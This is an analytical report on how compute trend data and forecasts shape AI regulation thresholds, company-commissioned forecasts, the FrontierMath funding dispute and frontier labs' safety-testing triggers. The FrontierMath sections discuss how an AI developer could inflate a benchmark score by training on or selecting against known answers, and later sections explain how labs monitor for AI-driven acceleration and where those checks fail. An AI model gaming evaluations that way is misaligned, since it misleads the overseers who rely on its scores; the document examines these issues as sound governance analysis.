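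Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a basis for regulatory thresholds mainly on practical grounds. A company can calculate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it rises with cost, so a threshold can spare small developers. Methods of counting operations differ somewhat, but they think the details aren't critical while frontier compute grows fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of a factor of two equals six months of growth.

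They also estimate that a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about rental prices. They cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ will cost $7 million after about seven years, even if algorithms don't improve. A fixed threshold will therefore gradually reach the smaller companies it was supposed to spare.

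The case for using the threshold as a first filter is stronger when it catches a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. The developer of a harmless model loses some time and money on tests and can then ask for an exemption. But nobody has to test a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, so accurate tests later in the process don't help. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the California bill, told KSL that 10²⁶ was a clear way to exempt models already known to lack the ability to cause critical harm. That is a good reason to exempt the models of 2024, but it gives little reason to exempt a model trained with the same amount of compute and the methods of 2028.

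Heim and Koessler partly answer this by pointing out that the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of users or the quality of its training data. A model can therefore enter the stricter category without reaching 10²⁵, but the Commission would first have to notice it. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told KSL that developers were getting more out of smaller models and that the threshold was already starting to become obsolete.

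JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) also expects more efficient training to weaken FLOP as a measure, but accepts that companies need some kind of bright line, because a test with many qualitative parts would leave them uncertain. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the California bill, defended compute for lack of a better measure, calling the number "sort of the best thing we have".

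A threshold on training compute doesn't count inference scaling, the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer a question. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that rapid growth in compute used at deployment could derail efforts to govern AI through training thresholds. He thought the effects were less clear when inference is used during training, where a model generates long chains of reasoning and learns from the successful ones.

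The distinction affects which compute counts toward a legal threshold. Under the EU Act's recitals, training compute includes compute spent on generating synthetic data and on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so a provider would have to count much of the inference done during training. Heim and Koessler had instead advised regulators to count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model.

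GovAI wrote its advice a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which gave developers a strong incentive to use much more compute for later training. If later training's share of compute has grown a lot, the EU's broader definition will have held up better than GovAI's advice. Neither definition covers compute that customers use after release.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest that regulators could lower a threshold by about a factor of ten to leave room for future improvements. They also say that compute would become a worse proxy if the main training run came to matter less, but they expect any such change to be gradual.

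### How many models a fixed threshold will catch

In 2023, Hacker thought a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would catch too few models. Sixteen months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) warned that it could catch too many. The paper forecasts how many models will exceed each compute threshold by the end of 2028. Kumar worked on it as a GovAI fellow, and it depends on trend data more than GovAI's other compute papers do, because the forecast is its main result.

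Kumar and Manning first estimated the growth of total compute from two sources. In Epoch AI's database of notable models, the compute used for training grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Dean (2024) forecasts that the compute available for training and running models will grow 3.4-fold a year, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips used for AI. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times as much weight, which they call a subjective choice, and arrived at 4.1-fold growth a year.

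Next they assumed that 40% of the compute would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. Estimates of this share differ widely, and one of Epoch AI's own models had put it at 90% for 2024.

The last step is to split the training compute among models of different sizes. From 2017 to 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used roughly 90% of it, and each tenfold-smaller size range used about a tenth as much as the range above. In 2023, for example, the models in the database used 1.35 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. The largest, Gemini Ultra, used 5 × 10²⁵, and all the models that used at least a tenth as much, including Gemini Ultra, used 1.22 × 10²⁶. For each future year, the simulation draws random models from every size range until the compute for that range runs out.

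The result is sensitive to how much of a year's compute the largest model uses. At most two models of that size can exist if each uses half, but there could be twenty if each uses 5%. Kumar and Manning varied the share between those values over 1,000 runs of the simulation. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
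|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

They tested the method on 2020 through 2023, and every historical count fell inside its interval. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weakened by their having fitted the model to data from those same years. The 2024 count is a better test because they left that year out of the fit. The model gave 23, against Epoch AI's count of 24, although they had set the size of the largest AI model of 2024 to match the database.

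By mid-April 2025, Epoch AI's count had reached 30. If new models kept arriving at the average pace since the start of the year, there would be about 45 by the end of 2025, which matches the median. Epoch AI said that six had come out in the previous two months. That pace would give about 55, still within the interval. Later counts will be harder to interpret, because undisclosed training runs could keep the public count low while the real number rises.

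The forecast also doesn't measure how many models regulators will have to deal with. Kumar and Manning point out that EU rules don't apply to models available only in China, for example, and might not apply to image and video generators. But a company that modifies someone else's model could fall under the rules, and the forecast leaves such companies out.

They conclude that governments can either build the capacity to supervise many more models, with lighter duties for the less risky ones, or reduce the number of models covered. The general warning holds across the forecast interval, since even the low end for 2028 is more than three times the count in April 2025. But the data can't narrow the range of 103 to 306 models, so a regulator hiring staff still wouldn't know how many models to prepare for.

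"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" also examines a threshold that moves with the frontier. If a rule covers only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far, the median forecast is 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028. That would give regulators a much steadier workload, but whether the rule is a good one depends on where the danger comes from. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can help someone make a weapon, it can still do so after another company trains one a hundred times larger, yet a moving threshold would stop covering new models of that size. This matters less if the main worry is unfamiliar abilities at the frontier.

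### Have GovAI and the EU changed their minds?

GovAI researchers have continued to support a compute threshold, but their emphasis has shifted from missing dangerous models to covering too many. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues worried that better algorithms would make smaller models dangerous, and suggested a threshold that would fall automatically as models improved on standard tests. A year later, Heim and Koessler wrote that better algorithms were a reason to lower the threshold, while growing numbers of small developers above it, or evidence that models above it were safe, were reasons to raise it. Kumar and Manning's 2025 paper is mostly about covering too many models. These papers have different authors, so the shift may reflect their individual views as much as what GovAI had learned.

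Heim and Koessler also found a legal argument for updating the EU's threshold over time. The Act targets models whose abilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced" models, without fixing a date. They read this as meaning the most advanced models at any given time, so the Commission would have to update the 10²⁵ threshold as models improve.

The Commission can change the threshold by secondary legislation. In 2025 it planned guidance with further FLOP thresholds to determine which models count as general-purpose and when a modified model is subject to its own obligations, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons. Companies would be able to contest the result in each case. The Commission was also looking at alternatives. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study from the Commission's in-house science service,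 the Joint Research Centre, which proposed using the number of people who use a model as an indicator of risk.

The Joint Research Centre also turned directly to people who measure compute trends. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre, discusses the considerations behind the EU's compute threshold. The study has the same main title as Heim and Koessler's paper, and Heim and Epoch AI's Jaime Sevilla are two of its four authors. Its abstract in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* presents much the same two ways to estimate training compute as OpenAI's 2018 post. The study also proposes regular reviews and a procedure for adjusting thresholds over time.

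This study is the best evidence that trend researchers have contributed to the EU's rules, and it concerns how to apply and revise a threshold that was already law. The Joint Research Centre (2025) says its collection of six studies is meant to inform the Act's implementation. A Commission consultation paper republished by Open Future (2025) also says the centre was supplying scientific evidence for the guidelines on general-purpose models. The study carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

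### People who carry the numbers with them

Heim's career shows why citation counts miss some of the influence of compute data. While at GovAI, he co-wrote the 2022 paper on compute trends, a defence of compute thresholds, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. By January 2025 he was publishing at RAND, where he analysed the AI Diffusion Framework and its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. He also co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's study that year. At each of these places, he could explain what the compute data showed and where it was weak without anyone citing Epoch AI.

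Markus Anderljung has also worked with several institutions while staying at GovAI. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists him under both GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He reviewed the draft of the California report and served as a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was among the users who told Epoch AI they found its material useful. Cullen O'Keefe was at OpenAI when he helped lead *Frontier AI Regulation*, and by early 2024 he was also at the Institute for Law & AI, which published its own article on compute thresholds.

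In their acknowledgments, Kumar and Manning thank Heim, Anderljung and several Epoch AI researchers for feedback on a paper that uses Epoch AI's database. The feedback probably improved the paper, since the people who collect the data know its gaps best. But GovAI, Epoch AI, RAND and the Joint Research Centre draw on some of the same people, so they aren't four independent sources on compute thresholds.

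Staff moves gave people the chance to pass on ideas, but no public drafts or colleagues' accounts show whether this affected the two 2023 thresholds. The EU's threshold might provide better evidence, because the Commission would have to adopt a formal act to change it. If it did and gave its reasons, outsiders could compare them with what Heim, Sevilla and their co-authors had recommended.

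## Forecasts and studies that AI companies commissioned

When a company pays for a forecast, outsiders can sometimes compare the forecast with what the company did next. This comparison is a better test of influence than a citation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both commissioned such work, for purposes ranging from planning a product launch to testing models on mathematics.

### OpenAI's forecasters and the launch of GPT-4

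Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried that the launch would intensify the race between AI developers. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, uses the term "acceleration risk" for the possibility that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward the arrival of more powerful AI. OpenAI recruited forecasters to predict how changes to the launch, such as a different release date, publicity plan or way of selling access, would affect concrete indicators of this risk. It chose them by their measured record in forecasting competitions, so they didn't need to be AI researchers.

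The forecasters predicted that several measures would reduce acceleration. The two that OpenAI names are delaying the launch by another six months and giving it less publicity than GPT-3's launch received.

OpenAI had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch, and cites acceleration risk as one reason. The forecasters favoured a delay beyond those six months, which would have lasted until September 2023 if counted from the actual launch.

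OpenAI doesn't say when it consulted the forecasters, so the launch in March might already have included some of the extra delay. OpenAI had been revising the model and its launch plans since early August 2022, and it could have asked the forecasters that autumn, while planning an earlier launch. But OpenAI doesn't say that it postponed its main product on their advice, and it would have had good reason to say so if it had.

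OpenAI partly answers the advice on publicity, saying it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet may not help much when people can easily try a new ability. It doesn't name these launches, but ChatGPT, which it had released with little fanfare in November 2022, fits the description. OpenAI gives no similar reply about the delay.

OpenAI's account also omits the number of forecasters, the indicators they predicted and the size of the effects they expected. The size matters most, because a six-month delay would probably be justified if it halved the risk but might not be if it reduced the risk by 2%. OpenAI could also have believed the forecast and still decided against waiting. It describes the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling useful applications and learning from deployment, and it had asked the forecasters about only one kind of risk.

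Forecasts like these are hard to check. A prediction that competitors will release fewer models if OpenAI waits six months can only be scored if OpenAI waits. Forecasting competitions mostly ask whether an event will happen, so a good record in them is weaker evidence of skill at predicting the effects of a choice. OpenAI called its approach "still experimental" and said it was working on more reliable estimates.

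A footnote in the same document quotes a promise from OpenAI's charter that would give a forecast much more weight. OpenAI would stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. AGI is roughly AI that can do any cognitive task as well as a skilled person. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, so someone would have to decide whose estimate of that chance to use.

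On the scale of influence used earlier, the GPT-4 forecasts were an input, because OpenAI asked for them while preparing the launch and the questions were about choices it controlled. The public evidence suggests that the company heard the advice to wait longer but didn't take it.

### When Gemini's successors would pass the danger tests

In January 2024, Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 1.0 models for dangerous capabilities. Mary Phuong and colleagues published the work later that year. The company also hired eight superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, to predict, among other things, when future models would reach certain thresholds on the tests.

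Their predictions can be scored by giving later models the same tests. This is easier than scoring the predictions about GPT-4, which requires imagining a launch that never happened. But companies improve their tests and give models better tools, and either change can shift when a model first passes. A fair comparison would have to use the original tests and scoring rules.

Forecasts of this kind could help a company prepare safeguards before it needs them. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a post by the company's safety researchers, acknowledged that the company's safety framework contained no commitments and explained that the science was at an early stage. One reader found this alarming and quoted the framework's promise to "formulate a response plan" when a model reached the thresholds. Under that rule, the company would start planning only after a model had reached them.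 A forecast that a model was likely to do so within a year would have been a good reason to write the plan in advance, but the rule didn't require anyone to consult forecasts.

### What Epoch AI projected for 2030

Google DeepMind then commissioned a much broader study of what would happen if current trends in AI development continued until 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, states that its conclusions are the authors' own and not necessarily Google DeepMind's. The authors extended the recent growth of each input unless they found a clear obstacle. The table gives their main projections.

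| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest model | 4 to 5 times | 10²⁹ FLOP, or about 1,000 times the leading models of 2025 |
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster | 1.9 times | About $200 billion |
| Cost of training one leading model | 2.5 times | Billions of dollars |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1 times | About 10 gigawatts |
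| Revenue of the largest AI developers | 2 to 3 times | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The two costs differ so much because a company can use a cluster for many models, and each model accounts for only part of the hardware's useful life.

These are rough figures. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was among the largest models when the study came out. A thousand times that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, five times the figure in the table, or about a year's growth at the projected rate. The power projection also depends on the starting point. Epoch AI wrote that the largest runs already used more than 100 megawatts. A run of exactly 100 megawatts, growing 2.1-fold a year, would reach about 4 gigawatts after five years. To reach 10 gigawatts, it would have to start near 245 megawatts. The study also gives AI's share of world electricity demand in 2030 as 1.2% in its summary but 2.4% in a worked example.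 These gaps matter for deciding how many new power stations to build, though not for judging whether AI will need them.

### Is there anything to stop the growth?

Epoch AI examined the most likely obstacles and concluded that none would clearly end the trend before 2030. It was least sure about investment, but argued that AI companies' revenue would justify the spending if it kept growing two- to threefold a year, and that developers' and chipmakers' plans were in line with the trend until 2028. This is reasonable evidence that funding will continue for a few years, but weaker evidence that it will last to the end of the decade, because spending plans and share prices reflect investors' expectations and would look much the same shortly before a downturn.

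Epoch AI also considered whether training data would run out. It estimated that people had written between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, and thought that the largest training runs could exhaust this stock before 2030. Images, video and audio might expand the supply tenfold. Developers can also use models to generate training data, especially in programming and mathematics, where software can check many of the answers. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. Epoch AI was confident that developers would have enough data of some kind, but less sure how widely generated data would help.

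The argument about chips looks weaker once it is carried forward to 2030. The total computing power of installed AI chips grows about 2.3-fold a year, more slowly than the compute used for the largest training run. Epoch AI saw room for this because one such run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity. But if training runs don't get longer, that share grows by a factor of between 4/2.3 and 5/2.3 every year. After five years it would be

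2.5% × (4 / 2.3)⁵ ≈ 40%

at the slower rate, and about 120% at the faster one, which is impossible. Longer runs would ease the problem, but Epoch AI expects their length to level off. It also expects companies to keep using a similar amount of compute to serve customers as to train models, which would be difficult if a single training run took 40% of the world's AI chips. So the trend could just about last until 2030 at fourfold growth, but chip production would have to speed up for it to last at fivefold growth.

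Power is the most visible constraint, since few power stations can produce 10 gigawatts. But developers can spread a training run over several sites, and solar panels with batteries or off-grid gas turbines are quick to build. Epoch AI accepted that runs needing more than a few gigawatts might be impossible to organise by 2030, but it still expected the largest to need several gigawatts, in line with the data centres companies were planning.

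### What the study could tell Google DeepMind

Epoch AI forecast abilities by fitting an S-shaped curve to the best score on each benchmark over time. It projected that AI would solve a standard set of software repair tasks in 2026 and a harder set of research engineering tasks in 2027. AI could also solve FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own mathematics benchmark, as early as 2027. Epoch AI's most cautious claim about productivity was that AI assistants would probably make researchers at least 10 to 20% more productive at desk work.

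They expected much slower effects in medicine. New drugs take about eight years to get through trials and approval, so most of those that would be approved in 2030 were already in trials. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's own presentation of the study, Owen (2025) notes more generally that the effects on society may lag well behind the technology, by different amounts in different fields.

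The study does not predict when AGI will arrive, which is the question that matters most for many governance plans. It explains that existing benchmarks may leave out the tasks that are hardest for AI, and that nobody knows how much compute those tasks will require.

The report also does not examine risk, though it mentions that some of the scientific abilities it forecasts could help people carry out cyberattacks or create biological weapons. It takes no position on regulation. It focuses on scientific research, partly because leading AI developers, including Google DeepMind, say this is one of their goals. Two of the four fields it covers are molecular biology and weather prediction, where Google DeepMind has well-known systems. A client can influence a study this way, through the choice of questions, without changing its conclusions. That doesn't make the projections wrong, but a safety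 team would have needed a different study as well.

There is little evidence of how Google DeepMind used the answers. Rohin Shah told Epoch AI about internal use of the Rosetta Stone method, but that was a separate commission. The study may have helped the company's policy staff, because an independent projection that AI will need gigawatts of power, and that meeting this demand is feasible, would help any large developer argue for faster permits. It is a guess that the company commissioned the study for this reason, and it could equally have wanted a public reference for everyone in the debate.

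### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

OpenAI paid Epoch AI for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. Part of the benchmark's appeal was that its problems were secret, since a model that has seen the answers in training can repeat them without being able to solve the problems. Ars Technica reported that the questions remained unpublished "so that AI companies can't train against it".

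On December 20, OpenAI presented its new reasoning model, o3, and reported that the model had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had apparently told Epoch AI not to disclose the funding until that day.

In January an Epoch AI contractor complained about this in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* summarises the complaint. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems and, according to the post, didn't know of OpenAI's involvement even after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most had assumed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

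Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that its contract had prevented it from disclosing that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and could see much of the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

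- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them.
- It can see the problems and solutions, except for 50 held-out problems whose solutions Epoch AI keeps to itself.
- Epoch AI can test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results.
- Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers with anyone else.

Epoch AI had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November announcement but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. It admitted that the contract had always allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Many of them didn't know that a company was involved, which the contract's restriction on naming OpenAI doesn't explain.

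The statement also corrected Besiroglu, who had called the held-out problems "unseen-by-OpenAI" and said that they let Epoch AI verify results independently. OpenAI would receive the text of those problems but not the solutions. Epoch AI was also still finalising the set, so it could not have used the finished version to check o3's score in December.

### Could OpenAI's access have raised its score?

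Besiroglu said that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train models on the problems. People at OpenAI also denied using the data to guide o3's development. The timing partly supports their denial, because work on the problems had begun only around September 2024, which left little time for them to affect a model announced in December.

One of the mathematicians doubted that anyone could check such a promise, and pointed out that developers often train on data without noticing. A company could also benefit without training on the problems, by testing several versions of a model on them and keeping the one with the best score. Some of that version's lead would be luck. These concerns don't show that o3's result was inflated, but they would not have arisen if OpenAI had lacked access to the answers.

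The held-out problems can be used to detect large distortions but not small ones. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems, its score on a random set of 50 would fall between about 13% and 37% in 19 out of 20 cases. A drop from 25% elsewhere to 5% on the held-out set would therefore clearly show that something was wrong, but a drop to 20% could be due to chance.

OpenAI later commissioned a harder tier of 50 problems, and Epoch AI (2026) kept back 20 of them. That is a larger share than before, but with only 20 problems, the same calculation gives a range of about 6% to 44%.

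Because OpenAI owns the FrontierMath problems, its competitors can ask Epoch AI to test their models but can't look at the full problem set to find out why a model failed. Even so, Epoch AI lists a 2026 project in which Google DeepMind paid to have its "AI co-mathematician" tested on FrontierMath. Google DeepMind presumably trusts Epoch AI to run the test fairly, or at least thinks that its own customers do.

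### Trusting a measurer that its subjects pay

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have all been clients of Epoch AI, which also measures their models. Several competing clients are better than one, because a bias toward any of them would annoy the others. But all four benefit if the public believes that AI is improving fast and is worth large investments, and competition among them does not correct a bias in that direction. Epoch AI also discloses that it holds some semiconductor and AI shares as part of a diversified portfolio, so it would gain a little if the growth it projects came about.

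Epoch AI depends on AI companies only to a limited extent, since most of its funding comes from grants. Its conclusions also don't read like advertising. *AI in 2030*, which it wrote for Google DeepMind, lists the faults of current models, including made-up facts and unreliable reasoning, and warns that its extrapolations would be too aggressive if developers had tuned their models to the benchmarks. The warning applies to FrontierMath in particular, because if OpenAI's access to that benchmark had inflated its scores, the error would have carried over into the forecast.

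After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to disclose industry funding and data access to contributors before they take part, and to the public without being asked. It now publishes a list of its clients. Disclosure makes the next benchmark easier to judge, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and OpenAI has continued to pay for work on FrontierMath, including an audit of the data in 2026. A regulator who wants to attach a legal duty to a benchmark score would therefore need to know who paid for the benchmark, who owns the questions and who has seen the answers.

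### From a paid answer to a decision

These commissions show that AI companies want forecasts and measurements enough to pay for them. Paid work can also give outsiders access to people and plans they would otherwise only read about. OpenAI's forecasters, for example, considered changes to a launch before it took place. Epoch AI says it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, partly because they can tell it which questions are worth working on.

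A company that commissions a forecast or study may not act on it. It may want a second opinion on a plan it has already settled, or a number it can show to others. Companies rarely publish what they had planned beforehand, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the results made a difference. The Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters, says it has worked with leading AI companies to inform their decisions but can't go into specifics. That private work could include launches that a forecast did delay, or more cases like GPT-4.

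## Trend measures inside company safety rules

A company can more easily ignore a forecast it paid for than a rule in its own safety framework. Anthropic's first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, required the company to test a model for dangerous abilities whenever effective compute had grown fourfold since the last tests, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic also had to test every three months, because engineers keep improving a finished model with fine-tuning and better tools, which add little training compute.

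### Testing intervals based on effective compute

OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon wrote similar triggers into their own frameworks, and both later dropped the numbers.

| Framework | Growth in effective compute that triggers tests | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 3 months |
| OpenAI (beta), December 2023 | More than 2 times | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of fine-tuning progress |
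| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 6 months of accumulated improvements |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No multiple | "Regularly" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No multiple | None |

Google DeepMind described its interval as an aim, while Anthropic committed to its own. At the growth rate given earlier, almost elevenfold a year, effective compute doubles in three and a half months, quadruples in seven and grows sixfold in nine, so Anthropic's three-month limit would usually have come before its fourfold trigger. The fourfold trigger mattered mainly when a single training run used far more effective compute than the last model, because Anthropic then had to test partway through the run.

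A model can become dangerous between tests, so the companies set a safety margin. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 units of effective compute and the company tests after every fourfold increase. If the tests raise an alarm only at 50 units, a model could pass at 49 and reach 196 before the next test. To be safe, the alarm has to go off at 25 units or below, so the margin must be at least as large as the interval. This works if ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and in that case no fixed margin is certain to be enough.

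The schedule did constrain Anthropic a little. When the company revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the time limit to six months so staff would not have to rush. Google DeepMind's 2025 version has no fixed interval, but under it the company may test more often, or lower its alarm level, if the rate of progress makes the margin too small. Google DeepMind therefore still has to track the rate of progress, but it can decide how to respond.

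The third version of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect in February 2026 and dropped the company's pledge to pause, also relies on judgment. Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports on its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must explain how the new model changes that report's analysis.

### Forecasts and growth rates as danger levels

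In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to forecast how risks would develop so that it would have time to prepare. The framework also required OpenAI to tighten security once a model reached a "high" level of risk or OpenAI forecast that it would. A forecast alone could trigger this requirement, although OpenAI did not specify who would make the forecast or how confident they had to be. The 2025 revision contains no such trigger, and OpenAI now decides on safeguards by judging whether a model has reached a given level.

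However, companies began using growth rates to help define the levels themselves. In OpenAI's 2025 version, one way a model can reach the highest level for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months.

Anthropic's 2024 policy went further and included an estimate of the trend. One of its thresholds was a model that could make the world's largest effective training compute grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average at 35-fold a year, which put the threshold at about 1,000-fold. The threshold depended heavily on this estimate. A rate of elevenfold a year, which covers a different period, would have put it at only about 120-fold.

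The test in Anthropic's current policy is whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. To apply this test, Anthropic needs a way to measure that pace.

### One scale for models that took different tests

Anthropic used to test its models' research ability with a set of automated tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them couldn't be speeding up research much. By April 2026, its models passed almost all of them. One task was to speed up the training of a language model, where a fourfold gain corresponded to four to eight hours of a person's work. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, averaged a 52-fold gain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still reported these results, but Anthropic did not use them to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. The *System Card* introduced the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a version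 of Epoch AI's capability index that relies mostly on internal benchmarks.

Both indices use the Rosetta Stone method, which Google DeepMind paid for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) suggested using the method to detect sudden accelerations in AI ability, such as might follow if AI automated AI research. Anthropic adopted it for this purpose a few months later.

The method is based on item response theory, which testing specialists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula now in use:

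expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

In an invented example, two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 73% on Easy and 27% on Hard, so the formula puts its ability 10 points above Easy's difficulty and 10 points below Hard's. Model B took only Easy and scored 50%, so it is 10 points below A. Model C took only Hard and also scored 50%, so it is 10 points above A. C is therefore 20 points ahead of B, although they got the same score and have no test in common. C should score about 88% on Easy. If A's ability is 140, then B's is 130 and C's is 150.

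Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties beforehand, so a computer estimates them together with the abilities. The slopes vary a lot. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale, but a model whose ability improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The formula also shows why the method is less reliable for the best models. At a slope of 0.1, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 51% takes less than half a point of ability, while raising it from 98% to 99% takes about 7 points. A few mislabelled questions can therefore shift the estimate for a model that gets nearly everything right. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection were too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, so its AECI score had wide error bars.

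### Dividing the new slope by the old one

To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots the AECI scores of its models over time and keeps only those that set a new record. It picks one model as the breakpoint, fits one line to the scores before it and another to those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The result, called the slope ratio, is 1 if progress has continued at the same rate.

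Suppose Alder, the invented company from earlier, has released five models:

| Model | Month of release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 120 |
| 2 | 6 | 126 |
| 3 | 12 | 132 |
| 4 | 14 | 134 |
| 5 | 16 | 142 |

The first four models gained one point a month. For simplicity, the lines here connect only the first and last model of each period. With the breakpoint at model 4, scores in the later period rise 8 points in two months, or 4 a month, so the slope ratio is 4. With the breakpoint at model 3, they rise 10 points in four months, and the ratio is 2.5. At model 2, the ratio is 1.6. The jump is the same in all three cases, but an earlier breakpoint lowers the ratio because the later period then includes more months of ordinary progress.

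The highest ratio is also the least reliable. If model 5's true score were 139, the ratio at model 4 would fall from 4 to 2.5. It would fall to 2 if the score were right but Alder had released the model two months later, for example to run extra safety tests.

Anthropic's data looked similar. The company tried three breakpoints and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. In the card's chart, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with it at Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview were released only two months apart, so the higher figure depends almost entirely on one new score and its date.

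The choice of benchmarks is another source of uncertainty, which Anthropic called the greatest. The fit used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models had scores on both the public benchmarks and Anthropic's, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable. Anthropic calculated the error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. It also removed whole families of benchmarks and checked whether earlier models would have looked like breaks in the trend when they were new.

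Anthropic's account of these checks is not entirely consistent. The card reports that the checks confirmed the "relative stability" of the slope ratio, but its conclusion says that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Both could be true if the trend always bent upward but by different amounts, which would be good evidence that something had changed but poor evidence of how much.

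Outsiders couldn't repeat the analysis, because Anthropic published the scores only as a chart. A statistical consultant had to read the values off the plot for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reported that outside parties thought the model was on trend on Epoch AI's public index, while the AECI showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader pointed out that both claims came from the same Anthropic scores, so the public index had not provided an independent check.

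### Why Anthropic decided that the model was below the threshold

A rising slope crosses Anthropic's threshold only if AI caused the rise, because the policy is meant to detect a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips could also raise the slope. Anthropic therefore uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. If overall progress has not accelerated, Anthropic can be fairly sure that AI has not sped it up, but if progress has accelerated, staff must find out why. The inference from a steady slope can still be wrong, since AI could be contributing more while something else, such as the growth of compute, slows down.

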